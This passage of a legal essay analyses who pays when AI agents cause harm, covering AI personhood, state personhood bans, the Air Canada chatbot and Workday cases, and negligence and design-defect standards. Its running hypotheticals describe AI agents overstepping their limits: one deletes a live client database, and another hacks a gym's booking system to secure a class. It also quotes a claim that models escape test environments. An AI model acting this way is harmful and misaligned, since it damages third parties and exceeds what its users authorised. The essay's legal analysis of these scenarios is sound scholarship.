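Supporters of AI personhood reply that the law can require more capital or insurance. If the entity had to hold $10 million, or insurance for that amount, the victims in this example would lose nothing. Before setting a price, an insurer would also want to know what the agent was allowed to delete. Kalantry doubts this is enough. Nobody yet knows how much harm AI can cause, so any required amount is partly a guess, and developers might underfund the entity. The victims would usually do better to sue the developer, which has more money than it set aside for the entity. Some scholars would let courts "pierce the veil", making the owners pay despite the company's separate status, but Kalantry notes that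 courts seldom do this to ordinary companies.

Ordinary company law already allows much of what Bryson and her co-authors feared. A developer can put a risky agent into a subsidiary with $1 million, without the law recognizing a new kind of legal person. But victims would be worse off in one respect if an AI did all of a company's work, because there might be no employee to sue. When a human employee carelessly injures someone, the victim can sue the employee as well as the company.

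The Delaware draft is confusing about the shield. It would require the owner to keep the company's total assets above its liabilities plus the minimum capital. If the minimum is $1 million, a company with $1 million in assets and $10 million in liabilities would need more than $10 million from its owner, and a creditor could enforce that duty. But another provision protects the owner from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which provision prevails. Either way, the owner would remain liable for its own misconduct, and the draft does not protect a separate firm that built the model. Jenkins (2026) reports that Ann Lipton, of the Business Law Prof Blog, has questioned whether the shield would work. Jenkins's own objection is more basic, that nobody should want to protect the owners of a dangerous AI from liability.

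Other critics would object even to a well-funded AI entity. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) fear in *The Rights Monster* that almost any right granted to AI, including the right to run a company, would lead to further rights and eventually disempower humans. They want natural persons to control AI systems and courts to be able to read the systems' decisions. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). His concern would remain even if the victims lost nothing, because an insurer could pay the clinic its $100,000 without anyone at the software company having to explain why an agent could delete live data.

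### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out the idea that a model can be sued. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, an essay by Tony Rost in The Regulatory Review. The law firm Orrick lists a similar Tennessee law, dated 23 April 2026. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes the view that English law reaches the same result without a statute.

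The sponsors have given different reasons. In Idaho and Utah they talked mainly about human dignity. Representative Brooks of Utah told colleagues that "a person is a person, and a tree is not", and the state's law also denies personhood to land, plants and the weather. Tennessee's sponsors mentioned robots appointed as chief executives (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, was more concerned with liability and said the bill would stop people from using AI to "avoid accountability under our laws" (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee*, 2026). A California law addresses that worry more directly by barring defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

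Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's bill by 94 votes to 2 on 23 March 2026. A Senate committee approved it in April, and on 21 April it became eligible for a full Senate vote, according to PRIA's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026). It got no further. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that Maynard said in June some of the ideas might return in new versions.

Ohio's bill is the most detailed on liability. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, an AI system could not own property, manage a company or bear liability, and any attempt to hold one liable would be void. Harm caused by an AI would be the responsibility of "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", even if someone had misused it. Developers and manufacturers could be liable for defects. A parent company could have to pay if someone had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary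 to avoid paying damages. In the $10 million example, the victims would have to prove that the maker chose $1 million for that purpose, which could be difficult if it had underestimated the risk.

The bill's drafting needs work. It defines "owner" to include any company that "creates" an AI system, so a developer could be responsible as an owner even without a defect, although the separate rule on developers requires one. In *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research staff, Strohacker (2025) also notes that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term. A House committee held three hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, at which the industry group TechNet opposed the bill. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* listed no later hearing as of July 2026.

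Rost described bills in South Carolina, Washington and Missouri as pending in June 2026. Those three states, Ohio and Oklahoma all begin new legislative terms in January 2027, so any bill not passed by then will have to start again. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September 2026 that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

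Kalantry, a critic of these laws, also opposes AI personhood but thinks that Idaho and Utah chose a bad reason for denying it. Their legislators equated persons with genetic humans and then had to make an exception for companies. Kalantry would instead ask whether an entity has morally relevant interests, or whether treating it as a person would benefit society. Companies qualify under that test, but current AI does not.

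Rost objects that the laws have no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing new evidence. Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost suggests a law that expires after ten years unless legislators renew it, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was pending when Rost wrote.

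Rost goes too far in saying that these laws settle the question permanently, because a legislature can repeal any of them. Rost's criticism is stronger against bills that also declare AI nonsentient, as Ohio's does. Such a declaration takes a position on an unsettled scientific question, and it isn't needed to decide who pays, since people regularly sue companies, which are not sentient.

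## Whether a company answers for what its AI does

Since the veterinary clinic can't sue the agent, its lawyer has to connect the deletion to the software company. Lawyers call this step attribution, which means treating an act, a statement or a piece of knowledge as belonging to a particular legal person. Companies rely on attribution constantly because they can act only through other people or things. When a manager signs a letter, courts treat it as the company's and seldom need to explain why. Attribution is harder with an AI agent because no manager chose the command.

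Attribution alone does not make a company liable. If the deletion counts as the company's act, the clinic must still show that the act was negligent, broke a contract or met the conditions of some other claim. The clinic could instead base its claim on what the company's staff did, such as giving the agent permission to delete live data. It could also argue that the company is liable for the agent's mistakes as an employer is for an employee's, which is the most disputed of these arguments.

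### The airline's chatbot

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to a grandmother's funeral, to buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before the flight. It argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. In February 2024, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees, according to *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and liability.

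*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is famous for the argument that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are the tribunal's paraphrase of the airline's position, though news reports attributed them to the airline. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) quotes the passage, which shows that the airline denied liability for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. This argument is worse, because it would also let an airline deny liability for what its check-in staff told passengers. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

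This settled whose statement it was, but Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which also requires carelessness. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* reports that the tribunal found the airline itself had not taken reasonable care. The airline had made that finding easy to reach. According to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), an employee represented the airline, and it apparently offered no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used or who had designed it. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide whether an airline would be careless if it had tested its chatbot on thousands of questions and missed one wrong answer. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind courts. *Moffatt* is a sensible precedent for treating a customer-service chatbot's words as the company's, but it does not establish that a company must pay for every wrong answer.

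The same reasoning could help the clinic. Suppose the software company's support chatbot had told the clinic that it didn't need to download the monthly copy because the company kept its own backups. That advice would be the company's, and a jury would have much less reason to put 20% of the fault on the clinic for following it.

It is harder to say whose words an AI's statements are when several firms helped to produce them. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains how the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce changed its approach to this problem in defamation law. Its draft statement asked whether an AI's creator was a "primary" publisher of what the AI wrote or a "secondary" one, which has more protection. The final version asks whether a firm participated in the publication or authorised it. A firm is more likely to have done so if it deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the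 public in the course of its business, or if it manually reviews the output before publication. The second factor gives firms a reason not to check their AI's statements, because checking makes them easier to sue as the publisher. However, a firm that checks nothing may still be negligent.

### Whose knowledge counts

Courts held companies responsible for their computers' output long before chatbots. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a driver let his car insurance lapse, had an accident and then paid the overdue premium. The insurer's computer reinstated the policy, backdated to before the accident. A U.S. federal appeals court ruled that the insurer was bound by the reinstatement. It reasoned that a computer follows its human programmers' directions, so State Farm's own people had made the errors.

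That reasoning does not fit a language model well, since no programmer directed the agent to delete the clinic's database. A better justification for the result in *Bockhorst* is that State Farm chose to let a computer process reinstatements, and a customer could not tell a considered decision from a mistaken one. Air Canada's passengers could not tell the difference either.

Some legal rules also depend on what a party knew, and a company that leaves a decision to software may have no employee who knew anything about it. Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded by means of an algorithm. B2C2's programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, in case market data ran short. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side cut off the data, and the exchange's software closed out other customers'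 positions by trading with B2C2 at the fallback price. One ether was then worth about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 received roughly

10 ÷ 0.04 = 250 times the market rate.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine replied that the other customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 knew it, or should have known, which can be a reason to undo a contract. No human on either side had known about the trades as they happened, so the majority of the court examined the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had chosen the price knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and meaning to profit from that. It found that he had not, and B2C2 won. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of such prices, and he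 concluded that the trader would have thought something had gone badly wrong.

The majority treated the programmer's thinking as the program's because the program was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same outputs. That reasoning does not work for an agent whose developer never thought about the transaction. Suppose the clinic's agent had opened a file labelled "live customer data, do not delete" seconds before the deletion. A court looking for a person who had read the label might find nobody. Mance's approach would let the court ask what a competent person would have understood from the same file. That seems the better approach for AI agents, because otherwise a company could reduce what it legally knew by giving more of its work to software.

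### California's ban on blaming the AI

California law now bars the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. AB 316 added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm and sues someone who developed, modified or used it, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The defendant may still raise any other defence, and the section specifically preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or entities. The version that legislators considered in spring 2025 lacked these exceptions. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read that version as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to one of these issues.

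TechNet also warned that the bill risked creating strict liability, a weak objection even to the earlier version. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability and removed only a "theoretical defense" that no one appeared to have used in California. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it anywhere. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a supporter, conceded that the bill would not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

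If the clinic sued in California, the software company could not escape liability by arguing that the agent acted by itself. A good defence lawyer would instead argue that nobody could have expected an agent to respond to a login error by deleting a live database, which the law still permits. Analysts for the Assembly's Judiciary Committee expected defendants to argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably, and thought the bill sought to rule this out. But with the exceptions added, the law expressly allows evidence about whether the AI's actions were foreseeable.

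Section 1714.46 therefore changes little about who should win. It may have more effect on what jurors hear, since some experiments have found that people blame the machine as well as the humans involved. It also saves plaintiffs the expense of answering a bad argument, which could matter to someone with a claim as small as Moffatt's.

### Whether an AI is like an employee

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks English law does not allow vicarious liability for AI agents, because one party can be vicariously liable only for a wrong by another legal person who is also liable for it. If vicarious liability covered AI agents as it covers employees, the clinic would not need to find the person who set the permissions badly.

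This conclusion is part of the taskforce's statement on accidental harms in English private law. The taskforce is generally confident that contract and negligence can deal with most of these harms, and that judges can adapt existing principles to the rest. The statement does not bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive.

The taskforce's logic is hard to fault as a reading of existing doctrine, but it has an odd result: a firm can reduce what it owes by automating, without becoming any safer. Suppose careless technicians at a record-keeping firm destroy ten clinics' databases, costing each clinic $100,000. The firm owes $1 million. It then replaces the technicians with AI agents, which destroy ten more databases in the same way. If the clinics can prove that a person was negligent in only four cases, the firm owes $400,000, and the other six clinics bear $600,000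 of losses unless their contracts protect them.

English law fills part of this gap with non-delegable duties. A party that owes such a duty can give the work to someone else but remains responsible if they do it badly. The taskforce's examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. The taskforce concludes that a hospital would probably be liable if an AI caused the kind of harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, even if the decision to use the AI was reasonable. The taskforce added this point between its draft and final statements.

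Non-delegable duties are exceptional, however. In *Woodland v. Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority could be liable for contractors' negligence during a school swimming lesson. The court described claimants who are especially vulnerable or dependent, such as patients, pupils and prisoners. A business that buys record-keeping software would be unlikely to fit that description. The court also required the contractor to have been negligent, so a later court would have to decide what counts as negligence when a machine replaces the contractor.

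In the United States, some scholars would extend *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, to the people and companies that AI agents work for. Their case is strongest where a company has replaced staff with an agent. The usual reasons for making employers pay still apply there, since the company chose the agent, profits from its work and can insure against its mistakes. But these scholars have to explain how an AI can commit a wrong if it has no legal duties to break. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* gives a firmer basis for this kind of liability as one reason to impose such duties on AI agents. It criticises the alternative of pretending that a human did what the AI did, because a court might then overlook important differences between the two.

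Giving an AI agent legal duties is a more modest proposal than full personhood, because the agent could have duties without owning anything or being open to a lawsuit. But courts may not need to give the agent duties at all. They could ask whether its conduct would have been careless in an employee, and make the company pay if so. This would require some pretence, but would be far less disruptive than inventing a new kind of legal subject.

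The analogy also limits liability, because employers do not generally pay for what employees do outside the scope of their work. The Assembly committee wondered whether the owners of a rogue AI would make the same argument. The company would probably lose that argument in the clinic's case, because the agent was doing its assigned job badly. It might have a better chance if the agent had started mining cryptocurrency on the clinic's computers. But the clinic could not then sue the agent, as it could a human employee, which is a good reason for courts to define the scope of an AI's work broadly.

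### A hiring vendor as an agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American case on "agents" and AI, the alleged agent is Workday, a company that sells software to employers. People sometimes wrongly describe the case as treating software as an employee.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023, he sued Workday but none of the employers. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains the legal theory that has allowed the case to proceed. Federal law forbids employers from discriminating in employment and defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. If an employer lets Workday decide which applicants to reject, Workday may be the employer's agent and therefore directly liable.

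In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but allowed claims of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Lin found it plausible that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, because its software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. By contrast, if an employer used a spreadsheet program to filter out everyone over forty, the company that made the program would not be the employer's agent, because the employer would have made that decision itself.

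A difficulty for the theory is that an agent normally acts under the control of the party it works for, called the principal, but employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules or watch them operate. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if the principal seldom uses it. An employer can override a rejection, switch off a feature, audit the results or end the contract. The power to override a rejection is good evidence of control, but the power to end the contract is weak evidence, because customers can do that with almost any supplier.

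Chang places more weight on who really makes the decision. Some Workday tools recommend candidates to a recruiter, who has the final say. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if the recruiter almost never disagrees, since the vendor is then in effect making the choice, but not if the recruiter treats the recommendation as one consideration among several. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download would also fall outside the theory, because no employer has delegated anything to it.

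This test is attractive, but a vendor often will not know how its customers use its tool. Workday could be an agent of a busy retailer that accepts every suggestion from its recommendation tool, but not of a law firm that uses the same tool and reads each application. Chang answers that vendors and employers can divide the risk by contract, as they already do. Such contracts help Workday, which has thousands of customers, more than they would help a small vendor facing a claim by millions of applicants.

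*Mobley* is still far from a verdict. In May 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group action on the age claim. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. In January 2026, Workday argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a position that two federal appeals courts have taken, according to HR Dive. Lin did not accept the argument. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reported on 2 July that she had largely denied a further motion to dismiss. The law firm Duane Morris describes that ruling as mainly procedural. Chang, writing in September, expected the case to reach summary judgment, where a judge can decide it without a trial, within the next few years. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated, or that Workday was in fact anyone's agent.

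The case is consistent with the British taskforce's view, because Workday is a legal person. It is of limited use to the veterinary clinic, because the words "any agent" come from employment statutes and the clinic has no similar statute to rely on. Under ordinary agency law, the clinic could perhaps argue that the developer was acting as the software company's agent, but a developer that only supplies a model looks much more like the seller of the spreadsheet. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law, which Chang uses to define an agent, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so on that view the AI agent that deleted the database was not an agent in the legal sense.

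### A user whose agent hacks a gym

These rules mostly concern companies, and they are harder to accept when the person using the AI is a consumer. Suppose a gym member tells a personal AI agent, "Get me into the Tuesday class." The class is full, so the agent uses a security flaw in the gym's booking system to remove someone else from it. This crashes the system, and the gym loses $5,000. The member had no idea that the agent would break into anything.

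*Moffatt* would help the gym if the dispute were about the booking. The member authorised the agent to book a class, so the member could hardly refuse to pay on the ground that software made the booking. A break-in is different, because the member did not authorise it. The gym might have a claim in contract if its terms forbade automated bookings. In negligence, it would have to show that a reasonable person would have expected trouble from telling an agent to book a class, and most people would not. The answer could change if the agent had reported that the class was full and the member had replied, "Do whatever it takes."

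On the taskforce's reading, English law would not make the member vicariously liable for the agent, and nothing in the relationship suggests that the member owes the gym a non-delegable duty. In California, section 1714.46 covers people who use AI as well as those who build it, so the member could not argue in defense that the agent had acted autonomously. The member could still argue that the break-in was unforeseeable, and might well win.

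The employer analogy would produce the opposite result. Booking the class was the agent's job, so the member would owe $5,000 for the agent's mistake, even though the agent perhaps costs only $20 a month. That seems too harsh. An employer can train its staff, supervise them and spread the cost of their mistakes over many customers. The member can't inspect the agent, change its training or easily buy insurance against its mistakes. Courts that adopt the analogy should probably limit it to businesses, or at least to users who control what the agent is allowed to do.

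The gym would do better to pursue the developer, which could have trained the agent not to exploit security flaws. But it has no contract with the developer, so it would need to prove negligence or a product defect. Its own failure to fix the flaw might also reduce what it recovered. Foreseeability would be only one part of the gym's case, but the developer would find it difficult to argue that hacking by an AI agent was unforeseeable, given recent events. In November 2026, Representative Sara Jacobs complained that AI companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

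### Making developers pay

Outsiders such as the gym have prompted much of the recent interest in new liability laws. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the White House wanted lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts warned that American law might not cover rogue agents. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds the most important gaps in the liability of model developers. If those critics are right, many victims would lose the lawsuits that the White House is relying on.

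Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for both users and makers of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Jacobs and Representatives Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, more directly targets cases like the gym's. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The gym is a third party, and nobody intended the break-in. If the gym did not have to prove carelessness, it would have a much simpler claim against a defendant able to pay. A rule that still required that proof would add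 little to negligence law.

Such a rule would need a good definition of "unintended". A developer does not intend its model to delete live databases, but the software company's decision to let the agent do so contributed at least as much to the clinic's loss. If the developer had to pay the whole $100,000 and could not recover a share from the company, the company would have less reason to add a confirmation step. The developer could then raise its prices for everyone or stop its models from deleting anything, which would make them much less useful for clearing out old test files.

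The draft will also not help anyone soon. It has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

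## Fault and defect: the standards for people and for machines

Once the veterinary clinic has connected the deletion to a company, the court needs a standard for deciding whether the company is liable. If the engineer had wiped the database by hand, the court would compare what the engineer did that evening with what a reasonable engineer would have done. If the clinic claims that the AI agent is a defective product, the court will usually examine the agent's design, which many other customers also use. The same deletion can therefore lead to different results even if no judge or juror has formed an opinion about machines.

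### One act or every copy

A court judging a person for negligence looks at one act on one occasion and makes little allowance for ability. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court refused to apply a lower standard to a man of below-normal intelligence. In a Minnesota case from 1919, a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing had to pay for running over a boy, because a reasonable driver could have stopped. Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, uses both cases to show that negligence is already close to strict liability for people whose best is below average. A driver who runs a red light after thirty years without an accident is still liable for the crash, and the verdict doesn't apply to any other driver.

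Claims about machines mostly concern design. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design, such as a loose bolt in a car that has just left the factory. Such defects are rare in software because the copies are identical. But if a design is defective, so is every copy. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), its new law on defective products, allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one that a claimant has already proved defective. A developer that loses the clinic's case may therefore face claims from all its other customers, while the engineer would face a claim only from the clinic.

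The clinic could also sue the developer in negligence for how its staff built the agent. In *You could be liable for not using AI*, Mandagere (2026) summarises the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a court will probably examine the data and the testing where a system has learned its behaviour from data. On the Taskforce's view, the claim may not succeed if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system failed.

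### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to define reasonable care mathematically comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

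For a precaution that only reduces a risk, P has to be the reduction in probability, not the whole probability. The software company expects its agent to cause one $100,000 deletion a year. If a confirmation step would prevent nine out of ten such deletions, it is worth

0.9 × $100,000 = $90,000 a year.

The company is negligent if it could have added the step for $30,000 a year in staff time, but not if the step would have cost $150,000.

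Jurors seldom hear the Hand formula, and a driver who glances at a phone has not estimated the probability of an accident (P) or the size of the loss (L). A company that runs thousands of identical machines can estimate both much better, so the formula suits such a company better than it suits most people.

### Two tests for a defective design

American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. Most states use some version of the risk-utility test, but some still consider consumer expectations.

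The risk-utility test is more or less the Hand formula applied to a design, so the label "strict liability" is rather misleading here. The plaintiff usually has to show that a better design was available at a reasonable cost, though not that an engineer was careless.

The consumer expectation test works well for familiar products. Everyone knows that a car's steering wheel should not come off, but it is less clear what an ordinary customer expects an AI agent to do when it gets a login error. The test could also hold machines to a higher standard than people if jurors expect more of machines, as some experiments suggest they do.

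### Ten crashes against five

Suppose human drivers in a city cause ten crashes a year, each costing its victims $1 million. The same number of self-driving cars, covering the same distance, cause five. Their maker could prevent three of these with a $2 million fix but has not done so.

Courts would judge the ten human crashes one at a time. Suppose six drivers were looking at their phones or speeding, and the other four could not reasonably have avoided crashing. The six careless drivers, or their insurers, owe $6 million, and the victims of the other four crashes get nothing from the drivers.

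In three of the fleet's crashes, a car drove at full speed into a pale trailer crossing the road. The $2 million fix would have enabled the cars to recognise the trailers. In another crash, a car swerved to avoid a plastic bag and hit a motorcyclist. Preventing that would have required $5 million of new sensors across the fleet. In the last, a child ran into the road 30 feet ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles an hour, and no car could have stopped in time.

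| Crash | If a person had driven this way | Consumer expectation | Risk-utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer (three crashes) | Negligent | Defective | Defective: $2 million would save $3 million |
| Plastic bag | Negligent | Probably defective | Not defective: $5 million would save $1 million |
| Child | Not negligent | Not defective | Not defective: no design would have helped |
| Crashes paid for | 4 of 5 | Probably 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

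The maker's lawyers would point out that the fleet halved the number of crashes. That is a good reason to allow the cars on the road, but it may not be a defence to the three trailer claims, because the risk-utility test compares the car with a better version of the same car, not with a human driver. Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, left open how much weight a court would give to a vehicle's overall safety.

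A good argument against making average safety a complete defence is that it would weaken the maker's incentive to fix defects. The maker would save $2 million by leaving the fix out, and the victims would lose $3 million. If the maker had to pay that $3 million in damages, it would probably pay for the fix. But if lawsuits led the maker to withdraw the fleet instead, people would drive themselves and there would be five more crashes a year. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the awards and how much profit the cars make.

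### The reasonable computer

Abbott thinks the second danger is serious enough to change the law. He starts with a crane operator who mistakes the drop-off point and lets a steel frame fall on a passer-by. The operator is liable only if the mistake was careless. If a computer runs the crane and makes the same mistake, Abbott believes courts would treat it like a flaw that makes a crane tip over, and hold the manufacturer strictly liable. He thinks the computer's mistake is much more like the operator's, since the computer has taken over the operator's job.

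He would therefore let a manufacturer show that its computer is, on average, safer than a person at the task. If the manufacturer succeeds, the court would ask whether the computer's act was negligent, as it would for a person, and would ignore the quality of the design. The manufacturer would still pay any damages. If a carmaker had predicted one death per 200 million miles, and plaintiffs showed the real rate was one per 50 million, strict liability would apply again.

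Abbott's main argument is that replacing human drivers can save more lives than improving the machines. Imagine one human driver and one computer driver, each covering 10 billion miles. The human causes one death per 100 million miles and the computer one per billion, which makes

100 + 10 = 110 deaths.

Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total to 100 + 1 = 101, while replacing the human with a second copy of the original computer reduces it to 10 + 10 = 20. Abbott concludes that at some point the law should accept a weaker incentive to improve machines in return for faster adoption.

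The arithmetic is right, but it does not show that strict liability slows adoption. Even if the computer's maker paid for all ten deaths, and carelessness caused only half of the human's 100 fatal crashes, human driving would still produce five times as many claims. A machine much safer than a person has lower liability costs under either rule, unless awards against companies are far larger. Abbott's concern is more convincing for a machine that is only slightly safer.

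Abbott's rule would not always reduce manufacturers' liability either. A reasonable driver would have seen the trailer and ignored the plastic bag, so the maker of the fleet would pay for four crashes, compared with three under risk-utility. Machines make some mistakes that no attentive person would make, and these would count as negligent under a test based on human conduct. Abbott accepts that a computer that is safer overall would probably still be liable where it performs worse than people do.

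He also admits that manufacturers would have reason to exaggerate their safety figures. He relies on plaintiffs to challenge the figures in court, which is reasonable after a fatal crash but less so for a $5,000 claim, where the damages would not cover a statistician's fee.

Others reject the proposal's direction altogether. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that leading experts' calls to upend conventional liability for robots are ahistorical and unnecessary to protect victims, and would rather make fault easier to establish. *Just Strict Liability* argues the opposite of Abbott. It holds that people owe each other care, and that someone fails to provide it by handing the task to a machine that cannot perceive or act as a human would. That person should compensate the victim even if using the machine was reasonable. This theory explains why a victim might feel wronged by a car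 with an excellent safety record, but it would also make someone who replaces a dangerous driver with a safer machine pay for the harm that machine causes.

### Judging people against computers

In the more radical second half of his proposal, Abbott would judge people by what a computer would have done, once computers are safer than people and practical to use. In his example, a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of someone driving at 40 miles an hour, and the car hits the child. A self-driving car of the same model would have stopped in about 100 feet, so the driver would be liable, however alert they were.

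The plaintiff would have to show that using a computer was practicable. The standard would not apply if no suitable computer existed, if the defendant couldn't get one, if it was prohibitively expensive, or if there was an overriding reason to use a person, such as a regulation requiring a human operator. Abbott would still let people drive, but at their own risk, and their insurance would become more expensive.

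A less drastic rule would keep the reasonable person standard but hold that a reasonable person would have let the car drive. Abbott rejects this rule because it would make people liable for choosing to drive even in conditions where they drive better than the computer. If self-driving cars were ten times safer in general but only half as safe on ice, a careful driver who skidded on black ice would be liable for having driven. Under Abbott's standard, the driver would not be liable if the computer would have skidded too.

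In the city with ten human crashes, the change could be large. If a computer would have avoided all six careless crashes and three of the other four, drivers would pay for nine crashes instead of six. Three of those drivers would be liable even though they had done everything a good driver could do.

Abbott replies that the law already treats below-average drivers this way, and that it makes no difference to a victim whether a person or a computer was driving. That is a good argument for compensating the victim, but a weaker one for calling the driver negligent, which implies that the driver should have behaved differently. Abbott acknowledges that his standard would make people essentially strictly liable. A legislature that wanted that result could make drivers strictly liable and require them to carry insurance, without asking jurors to compare them with a reasonable computer.

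Computers would eventually have to meet the same standard. A court could compare an Audi's stopping distance with that of self-driving Volvos, for example. Abbott leaves open whether the benchmark should be the industry's customary, average or safest technology. If it were the safest, every manufacturer but one could be negligent whenever its car did worse than the safest car.

### Judging the whole fleet

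Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed in 2017 that courts judge self-driving cars by the record of the whole fleet. He reasoned that one operating system in effect drives all the cars, so a court can assess its driving from aggregate data, whatever the circumstances of a particular crash. Under his proposal, a manufacturer meets its duty to design the system reasonably if testing before sale shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles.

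The manufacturer must also warn buyers that some crashes will still happen. Geistfeld suggested disclosing the annual cost of insuring the car, so that buyers can compare the risk as a number. The manufacturer would remain liable for broken hardware, programming errors and, with some qualifications, hacking. He argued that most states' existing tort rules lead to roughly this result, and wanted federal safety regulations to make it uniform.

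The fleet that causes five crashes where human drivers cause ten is exactly twice as safe. If the tests before sale had predicted this and the manufacturer had given the warning, the manufacturer would owe no damages for the design, even for the three trailer crashes. This gives manufacturers the certainty that Geistfeld thought they needed and spares them from defending the same software before a different jury after every crash.

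But the maker would then have much less reason to spend $2 million on the fix. To address this, Geistfeld would have regulators require updates after sale when safety problems appear. That could work if the regulator knows about the trailers and acts quickly, but a single victim with a lawyer can sue without waiting for the regulator.

His approach also depends on distinguishing a programming error from a crash that a fully functioning system could not avoid. In conventional software, an engineer can often point to the faulty line of code, but a system that has learned to recognise vehicles from millions of images may have no such line. The plaintiff would call the failure to see a pale trailer an error, while the manufacturer would call it a remaining risk it had warned about. The victims would get either $3 million or nothing, depending on how the failure was classified.

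The warning does little for the motorcyclist, who never bought the car. Geistfeld would partly address this by holding a manufacturer liable in negligence if it designs the car to treat bystanders worse than its customers, but the manufacturer would not be liable under this rule for a design equally dangerous to both.

### Professionals who do not use AI

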